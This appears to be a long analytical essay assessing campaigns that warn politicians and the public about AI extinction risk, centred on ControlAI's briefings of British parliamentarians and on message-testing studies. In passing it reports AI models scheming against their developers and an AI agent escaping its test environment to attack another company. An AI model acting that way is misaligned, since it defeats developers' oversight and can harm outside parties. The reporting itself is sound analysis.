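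Researchers also paid participants in these experiments to read the material, whereas voters can scroll past it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. This had little effect, and Velez argues that survey experiments probably overstate how persuasive chatbots are in ordinary use. They may well overstate how persuasive articles about superintelligence are, too.

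The experiments could also understate what a campaign can do. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thinks people are persuaded by hearing the case from a friend, then from a newspaper and then from a senator. Participants in the experiments read only a single text, so the results provide little evidence about whether repetition works.

Testing whether an argument still persuades people after a reply and a month's delay would not be expensive. One group would read the case for danger, another the case and a reply, and a third something unrelated. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lasting 5-point difference between two groups, researchers would need about 16 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 1,600 people in each. Surveying all 4,800 people twice would cost about $15,000 at Wilson's rate per online participant, plus extra for longer questionnaires and dropouts. ControlAI's plan, which depends heavily on the answer, has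 a budget of $50 million a year.

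## Which messages lead people to act?

In the University of Zurich experiments, headlines about extinction made readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but nobody asked them to do anything about it. Campaigners need some of the people who agree with them to sign petitions, write to lawmakers or attend meetings. Two studies have compared how well different messages about AI achieve this, and messages about extinction ranked last in both.

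### Eighteen messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to learn which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly drawn messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

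Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Respondents were more likely to reject messages about inequality, mental health and extinction, and extinction had the lowest average. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that extinction did worst "across all demographics", but in their detailed results extinction came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

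A single message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, lowered the mental health theme's average, which would otherwise have been about zero. Because each theme had only three messages, better writing might also have moved the extinction theme up a place or two, though probably not to the top.

The method is called maximum difference scaling. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people picked it as most compelling, minus the number of times they picked it as least compelling, divided by the number of times they saw it. Suppose that 100 people each see the same four messages once:

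| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 10 | (50 − 10) ÷ 100 = +0.40 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | (30 − 10) ÷ 100 = +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | (15 − 30) ÷ 100 = −0.15 |
| Extinction | 5 | 50 | (5 − 50) ÷ 100 = −0.45 |

The scores add up to zero, as they always do when everyone sees every message equally often, because each set produces one "most" and one "least". Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all of them are excellent. The table would look the same whether 90 of these 100 people would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages or nobody would. More sophisticated scoring methods have the same limitation, because people only compared the messages with one another.

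An average score can also hide a committed minority. The five people in the table who found extinction most compelling might all write letters, while the fifty who preferred jobs might agree but do nothing. The 2% of ControlAI's mailing list who contact a lawmaker when asked are roughly 3,600 people. A movement that depends on a few very active members could reasonably choose a message that most people dislike.

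### A trial with a real petition

The Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a better test in March 2026. For *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On the lab's index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

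The essay doesn't explain how the lab built the index, so it's unclear what a score of 14 means. Since the top score is exactly 100, the lab probably set the most effective topic to 100 and scaled the others to it. The lowest score is not 0, so zero must stand for something other than the least effective topic, perhaps the willingness to act of people who had read nothing about AI. If so, reading about extinction made people more willing to act, but only about one-seventh as much as reading about environmental harms.

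A seventh of the best effect could be large or negligible, depending on the size of the best effect. If 20% of people would sign without reading anything and the environmental text raised this to 30%, the extinction text would raise it to 21.4%. If the environmental text raised it only to 22%, the extinction text would raise it to 20.3%, and a campaigner would hardly notice the difference between the two texts. The lab may also have combined several measures into the index or averaged ranks, in which case even the one-seventh figure is wrong.

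Chance could also have affected the order. *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025), a funding proposal on Manifund, describes a plan to divide participants among eight conditions. If the lab kept to that plan, each group had about 430 people. With a quarter of them signing, two groups' signing rates would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Extinction's last place seems more certain than the order of the middle topics, because extinction also came last in the American survey.

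Critics of the campaigners have drawn bolder conclusions from what appears to be the same trial. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt gave it the headline "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", according to Reletter's *AI Panic*. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI education company, wrote that the extinction message had "largely failed" (Ng's *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*). A low place on a relative index shows only that other messages did better, so it doesn't establish either claim.

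The trial's main advantage over the American survey is that it asked people to sign a petition instead of asking them to predict what would move them. But clicking to sign at the end of a survey is about the easiest political act, and some signers would presumably have signed whatever they had read. The overall signing rate of more than a quarter doesn't show how many signatures each topic added.

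The results also differ on which message works best. Jobs led in the American study but scored only 58 in the British one, where environmental harms came first. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't test environmental harms in the American study. A petition suggests that the environmental message can work outside a study. Pownall's *Hold a UK-wide public consultation before further expansion of AI data centres* asks the British government to examine the effects on wildlife, water and energy. Parliament's website published it on 26 October 2026. It passed 10,000 signatures within three days and had 28,882 within six weeks, though it needs 100,000 before Parliament will consider a debate.

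### Why extinction might leave people cold

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, all drawn from research on other subjects. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI.

The first proposed explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of our mortality make us anxious, and we protect ourselves by clinging to our existing worldview and dismissing whatever disturbed it. On this account, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would attract attention and then make people defensive.

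Their own results don't fit this well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did better than messages about extinction. In focus groups on the children theme, participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after conversations with chatbots. The researchers also count *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, as a success of public persuasion. They explain that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. That may be right, but it would mean that messages about extinction by AI do worse more because people can't picture it than because it is deadly.

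The kind of fear may also matter. Anglia Ruskin University's *Climate policy support linked to emotions* reports that, in a study of 418 people in Britain, those who felt fearful were more likely to support policies against climate change, while those who felt dread were less likely to. Messages about extinction could produce either feeling. In Johanna's Oxford experiment, the most frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most, which is hard to explain if people simply reject such messages.

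The second explanation is that people misjudge exponential growth. Suppose some measure of AI's abilities doubles every six months. After five years, or ten doublings, it will be 1,024 times its starting level. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same amount of growth every six months will predict only 11 times. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments in which even highly educated people who knew about this bias made the mistake. This mistake could make a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, feel absurd.

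The bias is well supported, but we have little reason to think it stops people from acting on AI. Most Americans already say AI is moving too fast, and people respond only weakly to forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon. In an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, participants read forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. Shorter timelines made them slightly more worried about jobs but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

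Finally, people engage less with information unconnected to their own lives. Psychologists call this the self-reference effect, though the original experiments showed only that people remember words better when they relate them to themselves. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so it is harder to relate to than the loss of a child, which a parent can easily imagine.

Some evidence about AI supports part of this idea. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those about an identifiable victim increased it more than those about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The victim was someone other than the reader, so the experiment supports vividness better than self-reference. It also measured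 concern rather than action.

Other findings suggest that people don't need a personal stake to act. Respondents in the Clearer Thinking survey worried more about society than about themselves, and the Social Change Lab found that concern for others was one of the things that moved people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves recommend targeting the group they call "World Guardians", who feel their own jobs are fairly safe but often sign petitions and vote.

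*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives a different third barrier, which isn't in the paper it credits. It argues that motivating stories need someone to rescue, so a story in which everyone dies leaves readers feeling powerless. If powerlessness is the problem, campaigners could still write about extinction but try explaining exactly what a reader's letter would help to achieve. A simpler possibility is that most people think extinction is unlikely and prefer to spend their time on likelier problems. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

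### Caring without acting

The topics that worry people most are not always the ones that get them to act. In a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, 60% of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. But in the Social Change Lab's trial, messages about jobs were clearly better at moving people to act than messages about relationships. The two studies covered different countries and asked different questions, but a campaigner who chose between these topics using the survey alone would have picked the less effective one.

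Messages about jobs have a similar weakness. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work but rarely connected it with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone like this may find a jobs message the most compelling of four, and so count as a success in the message test, but respond by signing up for an evening course rather than taking political action.

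Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. The lab randomly assigned what people read, not how they felt about it, so this is only a correlation. People who were already angry with technology companies may be more likely both to get angry at a text about AI and to sign a petition against AI. *How does climate-related anger influence public engagement?* (Lubag, 2024) describes findings that anger about climate change often spurs activism and support for policy but doesn't necessarily lead people to change their own behaviour. Activism and support for policy would be enough for a campaign that wants new laws.

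People can also support a policy without holding the belief that campaigners think it requires. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, including a "kill switch" that companies could use to turn off AI in a crisis, tighter controls on chip exports, and more say for citizens over data centres. Campaigners for a kill switch may not need to convince anybody that AI could end the world. But a ban on superintelligence is a much bigger request than these, and it is harder to justify to someone who doesn't think superintelligence is dangerous.

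### Start with extinction or with nearer harms?

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to begin with jobs and children, then direct the pressure this creates towards laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. A parent angry about chatbots and suicide might demand safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability for companies. To test whether chatbots encourage self-harm, a regulator would need technical staff and access to the models. It could later use both to test whether a model tries to evade human control.

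They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into a single environmental agenda. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* similarly credits climate campaigners with making a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Some organisations want to focus on nearer harms for their own sake. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, wants AI to resonate as something "affecting people's material lives", according to the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*.

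Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigning on a nearer harm may not lead to control of superintelligence. Politicians could respond to angry parents with age limits or parental controls, declare the problem solved and do nothing about more powerful models. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), the Social Change Lab wrote that protests over specific harms from AI remained "disparate and localized" and had not yet joined up. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, describe a small movement that is also divided, between people who work on immediate harms and people who put extinction first.

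ControlAI leads with the risk of extinction to avoid half-measures. Carol's brother, for instance, would be satisfied if the data centre he opposes were built in another state, but the company could train the same model there.

The British trial can't settle this, because its petition called for AI regulation in general, while ControlAI wants support for a ban on superintelligence. Suppose that, per 1,000 readers, a message about the environment adds 100 signatures to a petition for regulation and a message about extinction adds 14. Suppose also that all 14 of those people would sign a petition for a ban. The environmental message is still better for ControlAI if 30 of its 100 signers would do the same, but worse if only 10 would. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, but this could be tested in a trial with one petition for regulation and another for a ban.

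People who favor messages about nearer harms can reply that the first message doesn't have to be the last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* suggests that a parent who starts paying attention because of AI companions may come to understand why companies can't make such systems reliably safe, and then see what that means for more powerful ones. It also proposes that the public make the issue impossible to ignore while experts draft the laws. This is plausible, but neither study followed people long enough to see whether interest in one harm leads to interest in another.

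Choosing a message because it polls well can also be dishonest. Ng opposes most attempts to slow AI development, but says he respects the intellectual honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction. He objects to organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". He thinks data centres are efficient for the work they do and that the public greatly overestimates their environmental harm. A campaigner who privately agrees with him about this, but talks about water use because it polls well, is misleading people.

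Choosing a topic isn't dishonest in itself. Someone who worries about both unemployment and extinction can talk to a trade union about unemployment, just as a doctor might mention a smoker's cough before lung cancer. It becomes deceptive when the speaker doesn't believe the argument, or when listeners would feel tricked on learning the real reason for the campaign. Trippenbach and colleagues deserve credit for publishing their strategy openly, but an opponent can now read it aloud at a hearing on child safety. Campaigners who lead with nearer harms would be safer if they also mentioned their fear of extinction, even briefly. The tests compared separate messages, so they don't show how much such a mention would weaken the appeal.

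### Keeping both parties on board

A message can also fail by appealing to only one side of politics. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* warns that once AI safety becomes one party's cause, the other will turn against it, as happened with climate change in the United States. The extinction message already shows signs of dividing people this way. When Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to persuade people that catastrophic risks were worth worrying about, liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

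That may be a problem with the messengers. Conservatives who distrust technology executives might listen to a general or a pastor who made the same argument, and Engagious's result doesn't rule this out. Some groups are already looking for other messengers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley where people who usually make videos about romance novels, climate change or technology tips learned how to tell their audiences that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

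Messages about nearer harms can also divide people. In Trippenbach and colleagues' survey, messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Messages about children had the broadest appeal. The environmental message that did best in Britain might be risky in the United States, where Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to see climate change as a grave threat. But opposition to local data centres has grown in both parties, perhaps because supporters of both dislike higher electricity bills.

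In Britain, voters on both the left and the right are concerned about AI. *UK AI Compass* reports that the voters leaving the governing Labour Party are the most worried about it. Those who have given up on the political system tend towards Reform UK, on the right, while those who think someone can still fix it tend towards the Greens, on the left. A campaign could reach both groups with the same complaint about AI companies, but the two groups may want very different things done about it.

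## Do politicians accept the argument once they are briefed?

ControlAI's advisers talk to politicians about extinction, the subject that did worst in both tests of messages for the public. By May 2026 they had briefed more than 160 British politicians, and about half of those who weren't already supporters had since signed the group's statement on AI. Alfour considers this strong, direct evidence that speaking plainly to politicians works. The strength of the evidence depends on who agreed to meet, what they signed and what they did afterwards.

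### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez describes the start of the campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. As a policy adviser at ControlAI, she briefed over 70 politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many were members of the unelected House of Lords (peers), and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

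She first looked for politicians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she began emailing people who had never heard of her, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected. She followed up relentlessly with those who didn't reply, assuming that the reason was usually a full inbox. She also tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague to approach next.

A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. García Martínez opens by showing the politician the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and letting them read the signatures, and some remark that even Bill Gates signed it. She doesn't start with the claim that AI could kill everyone, because the listener would ask how, and she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to make that case alone. She then explains why the signatories might be worried. Engineers grow AI systems instead of building them piece by piece,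 and Dario Amodei has guessed that we understand maybe 3% of how they work. She also describes an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions, and points out that nobody may open a bridge or sell a drug without first showing that it is safe.

She also brings press cuttings and polling, including a YouGov poll run with ControlAI in which 87% of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Finally, she asks the politician to support the campaign in public.

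By the time a politician signs, they have heard an argument, seen a list of eminent people who take it seriously, and learned that voters would probably approve. Any of these could explain the signature. Deferring to experts is sensible for a busy politician, but one who defers hasn't necessarily accepted the argument and may reconsider after meeting an expert who rejects it.

ControlAI treats the signature as a first step. It then asks supporters to speak publicly, raise the subject in Parliament and propose changes to the law.

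### Chicken recipes and company boards

García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks such as drafting a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some peers have no staff. Several politicians told her that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

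One peer gave a similar account during a Lords debate on regulating AI, which Westminster Brief reproduces. The peer had been briefed by a technology sector promising leaps in productivity and, on the other side, mainly by the creative industries and church leaders. Neither group typically explains why a superintelligent system might resist correction.

This supports the first premise of the awareness argument, that most politicians have not heard the case. It is better evidence for that than any of the public polls, because García Martínez talked to them at length. But the 80–85% figure is one campaigner's impression, and it describes familiarity with AI in general.

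A prepared adviser could answer most of the politicians' doubts on the spot. Some suspected that executives talk about extinction to attract investment. García Martínez replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" One politician trusted company boards to stop any project with unacceptable risks. García Martínez recommends asking in response whether boards always work perfectly. Others despaired of controlling superintelligence when governments couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet. Some people also assumed that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme.

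Her list of challenges doesn't include the objection that China or another rival would carry on regardless, though one peer built a speech around it in a later Lords debate. The objection may be absent because she was asking for British regulation, which a politician can support without solving that problem.

### Reading the statement

The signatories signed a statement of four sentences, which the forum writer lgonza and a co-author quote in full. In the first, they note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. That sentence is true whether or not the risk exists, so a complete sceptic could sign it honestly. In the second, they praise specialised AI for boosting growth, innovation and public services.

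The third sentence makes a stronger claim: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It uses "would" rather than "could", and the signatories assert it themselves instead of attributing it to experts. However, damage to security can fall far short of extinction, so a politician who worries about cyberattacks, or about a hostile state getting superintelligence first, can agree with the whole sentence.

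The last sentence calls on the UK to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its manifesto. A Labour MP could therefore sign out of party loyalty, and a Conservative could sign to embarrass the government for not keeping the promise, without either of them asking for a ban.

So a signature is good evidence that a politician supports regulation, but weaker evidence that they believe AI might kill everyone. When lgonza and the co-author describe the statement as "recognising AI extinction risk", they go a little beyond its text.

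Signing also carries little political risk. The politician's name appears on a campaign's website, few voters will see it, and no vote in Parliament follows from it. About half of the Westminster signatories are peers, who never face an election. MPs also sign many such statements. In a letter of 3 February 2026 on TheyWorkForYou (2026), a site that tracks what MPs do, a group of MPs demanded strong AI regulation to stop tools that produce sexualised images. The group included two of ControlAI's supporters, Anneliese Dodds and Ben Lake.

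Signing does carry some risk for politicians, though. People warned ControlAI that no politician would sign anything so strongly worded, and most of the first 70 didn't. If signing were only a polite way to end a meeting, more of them would probably have signed. Politicians also fear looking foolish, as Soares found when members of the US Congress praised his book in private but not in public.

### Would the other MPs sign?

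By mid-May 2025, one in three of the politicians García Martínez and her colleagues had met supported the campaign. On 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. By then, about 48.5% of the politicians who weren't supporters when ControlAI met them had become supporters.

If 48.5% of about 160 politicians signed after a briefing, that is about 78 people, so the other 47 signatories must have signed by email or before their meeting began. By lgonza's estimate, constituents' emails account for perhaps five to ten of those 47. More than a third of the signatories therefore signed without the 45-minute briefing, perhaps because they already agreed or were content to sign something that sounded reasonable.

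The signing rate also seems to have risen. One-third of the first 70 is about 23 people, which leaves 55 signatures from the next 90 meetings, or 61%. Some of the first 70 may have signed late, which would make this figure too high. But a rise is plausible, because the advisers had practised, AI had improved, and a politician could now see dozens of colleagues on the list. Supporters may also have introduced the advisers to like-minded friends, in which case the higher rate is weak evidence of how other politicians would respond.

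If just over a third of ControlAI's meetings were with MPs, as in the first round, it has met about 60 MPs, and 29 of them signed. The number who would sign if it briefed all 650 therefore depends almost entirely on the roughly 590 it hasn't met.

| How willing the unmet MPs are | Signatures from the 60 met | Signatures from the 590 unmet | Share of all MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just as willing as those met | 29 | 286 | 48% |
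| Half as willing | 29 | 143 | 26% |
| A tenth as willing | 29 | 29 | 9% |

Even the most generous assumption gives 315 MPs, 11 short of a majority. That assumption is surely too generous, because an MP who sets aside 45 minutes to hear a stranger's warning about AI is probably more open to it than one who ignores five emails. Many MPs also hold government jobs and can't easily sign a public demand that the government keep its promise.

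The politicians García Martínez met are closer to a random sample than they seem if she is right that silence mostly reflects a crowded inbox. ControlAI could check this with its own records by comparing politicians who agreed to meet after the first email with those who agreed only after the fifth. If the later group signed nearly as often, those who never answered might also sign if briefed. A better test would be to pick 100 MPs at random, try hard to brief all of them, and then survey them anonymously alongside 100 others. Anonymous answers would also separate what MPs believe from whether they want to be publicly listed as supporters.

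When Alfour cited ControlAI's 112 signatories in February 2026, a critic counted only about 35 MPs among them and doubted that this was impressive, noting that 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion about AI chatbots the same month. The critic looked up five signatories at random and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate effects of data centres. The critic guessed that no MP ranked an AI takeover among their top five issues.

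Alfour answered that experts had told ControlAI that politicians couldn't bear to hear about extinction, and that the signatures proved them wrong. He wants to lead politicians through a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last. He is right that politicians can bear to hear about extinction, since dozens heard about it from a stranger and then lent their names to the campaign. But the critic was asking whether the issue had become important to them, and a signature doesn't show that. The signatories' actions over the following months are better evidence.

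### Two debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control and thanked ControlAI for help with the speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He went well beyond the signed statement by asking the government to recognise an extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and seek an international ban.

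Several peers repeated points from the briefings. Lord Goldsmith quoted the 2023 statement and Amodei's 3%. Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI systems instead of building them like machines. Baroness Ritchie said she understood from ControlAI's advisers that no technical solution was in sight. García Martínez wants politicians to be able to explain the problem in their own words, and these three could. Speaking in a debate also takes more commitment than signing a statement.

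But some of the keenest speakers had been interested for years. Fairfax had first raised the subject in Parliament as a peer in his twenties, after reading a book about it. Lord Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, had taken a university course on AI in 1999. ControlAI lists Camrose and Clement-Jones prominently among its supporters, but a briefing is very unlikely to have introduced either of them to the idea. In the debate, Camrose asked for agreed definitions and better international coordination, and did not call for a ban.

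Other peers had different priorities. Baroness Bennett thought there was a lot of hype about human-level AI and talked mostly about power cuts. Baroness Kidron was at least as worried about Britain's dependence on American technology firms.

In the second debate, on 29 January, Lord Hunt, who also thanked ControlAI, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. By a rough count of Parallel Parliament's transcript, five of the ten speakers other than the minister favoured a moratorium or prohibition. The other five thought it unworkable, out of reach for now, or wrong.

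Nearly all ten politicians accepted that superintelligence could be very dangerous. Baroness Neville-Jones saw a possible "catastrophe for humanity" and thought a moratorium was highly desirable but not achievable soon with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko mentioned Yann LeCun's view that superintelligence is a long way off. He had talked to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham called a risk of around 10% "pretty significant" but was more afraid that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first.

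A better explanation of the danger won't help persuade someone like Markham, who already accepts it. He would need to see how countries could detect cheating. His speech also argued against a one-sided moratorium, whereas Hunt had asked about an international one, so a second conversation might have narrowed the gap. But it would have been about verification, which is much harder to cover in 45 minutes.

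The ministers who replied in the two debates also knew the argument, so unfamiliarity with it doesn't explain why neither promised a new law. Lord Leong told peers in the first debate that some experts expected human-level AI by 2030, and Baroness Lloyd said in the second that the AI Security Institute was tracking abilities that might help AI evade human control. Both defended the existing policy of regulating most AI at the point of use. When Baroness Berger asked on 3 February what superintelligence would mean for Britain, Leong acknowledged that it could significantly affect national security, as Parallel Parliament records.

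The debates are better evidence than the signatures of what briefed politicians think, because the speakers had to give reasons. Alfour's critic was not impressed by the debates, because the House of Lords has little power and discusses several subjects every working day. That is a fair judgement of the debates' effect on the law.

### From regulation to a ban

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cyber security bill. He had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's input, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. An emergency would mean a reasonable likelihood of severe, large-scale harm to human life, serious damage to national security, or widespread disruption of critical infrastructure. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such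 emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

Sobel's record fits Alfour's idea of increasingly difficult actions. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel supported binding regulation and named the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. By July 2026 he was arguing for a worldwide ban in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*. On 8 September he introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence.

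ControlAI had written the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would ban developing superintelligence in Britain, restrict the steps leading up to it and oblige the government to seek a global ban. Offenders could face large fines or prison. But bills from individual MPs rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

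Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Their request is the best answer to the complaint that ControlAI's supporters had only signed something vague.

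| What politicians did | Date | How many | What they committed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met ControlAI | By May 2026 | More than 160 | About 45 minutes |
| Signed the statement | By May 2026 | 125, including 93 at Westminster | Binding regulation |
| Co-sponsored the amendment | March 2026 | 11 MPs | Emergency shutdown powers |
| Signed the letter to Burnham | September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | A ban on superintelligence |

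If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of the Westminster signatories would have moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. The share may be lower, because some may have signed only the letter. Seventy members are roughly 5% of the two houses.

Events as well as briefings influenced these politicians. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped its test environment and attacked another company, and Sobel cited OpenAI when arguing for a ban. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the day Sobel introduced the bill. Some signatories might have asked for a ban after these events even without meeting ControlAI. But ControlAI had a bill ready and a list of sympathetic politicians to call, which let it respond to a week of alarming news with a demand to the prime minister.

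Supporters also don't all want the same thing. Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI industry. Berger also wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat and put guardrails in place. Investment in British AI is compatible with a ban on superintelligence, but most people would not expect a leading opponent of the race to ask for it first.

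The government declined to back the bill and was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) examines another reason for not legislating, which the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave at the Labour Party conference. He claimed that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train the most advanced language models there. He saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law. A company that trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is not the same as a ban.

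Burnham himself took the danger more seriously. On 30 November he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, which he called a dangerous tipping point. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wanted countries to agree on guardrails, including independent checks on developers and reliable ways to notice when AI is going wrong and step in. He did not propose a ban. In the days before, the AI Security Institute had briefed him and he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office under his predecessor.

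Burnham heard the case from people with far more authority than a campaign group and accepted much of it, but he still chose the milder policy. His response looks a lot like that of the American voters who preferred guardrails to a ban by 66% to 21%.

### Did ControlAI recruit faster than other campaigns?

To judge whether 125 signatures in 16 months is a lot, lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI recruited politicians at or near the fastest rate, with fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. They disclose that they both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some of ControlAI's staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. These ties are a reason to look at how they counted, though they don't make the comparison wrong.

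Greenpeace collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign from local councillors, so neither campaign is very informative about recruiting parliamentarians. The Conservative Environment Network and the anti-poverty charity Results UK counted members of broad groups built up over 15 and 40 years respectively. The Net Zero Scrutiny Group, a faction of Conservative MPs, gathered about 50 signatures on open letters in three years. The two closest comparisons are Zero Hour, which seeks support for a climate and nature bill, and the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on European Union membership.

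| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Time | All politicians per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |

ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour disappears when we count only MPs, who have most of the power. Zero Hour had only one or two people working on Parliament, while ControlAI had three. The People's Pledge and a Friends of the Earth climate campaign both recruited MPs more than twice as fast as ControlAI. The Friends of the Earth campaign gained the support of 412 MPs over three and a half years.

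Lgonza and the co-author can fairly reply that ControlAI had a harder subject. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum when the People's Pledge began. Hardly any politician had heard of superintelligence in 2024. But a new subject also has advantages. The parties had no settled positions on it, so MPs who signed weren't defying their leaders, whereas a Conservative who backed a referendum on Europe was taking a side in a bitter dispute. AI also filled the news throughout those 16 months, which gave the subject free publicity.

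The comparison also rates ControlAI's request as "high" commitment, a level for which it gives the example of publicly backing specific legislation. The letter of September 2026 would be a better basis for the comparison because, unlike the statement, it names legislation.

Recruitment seems to have slowed after the first year. ControlAI's campaign had 112 signatories in February 2026, 125 in May and, according to Ahmed, still "more than 125" at the end of July. There may have been few easily persuaded politicians left, or ControlAI's three advisers may have been busy with the bill.

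### Canada, Germany and the United States

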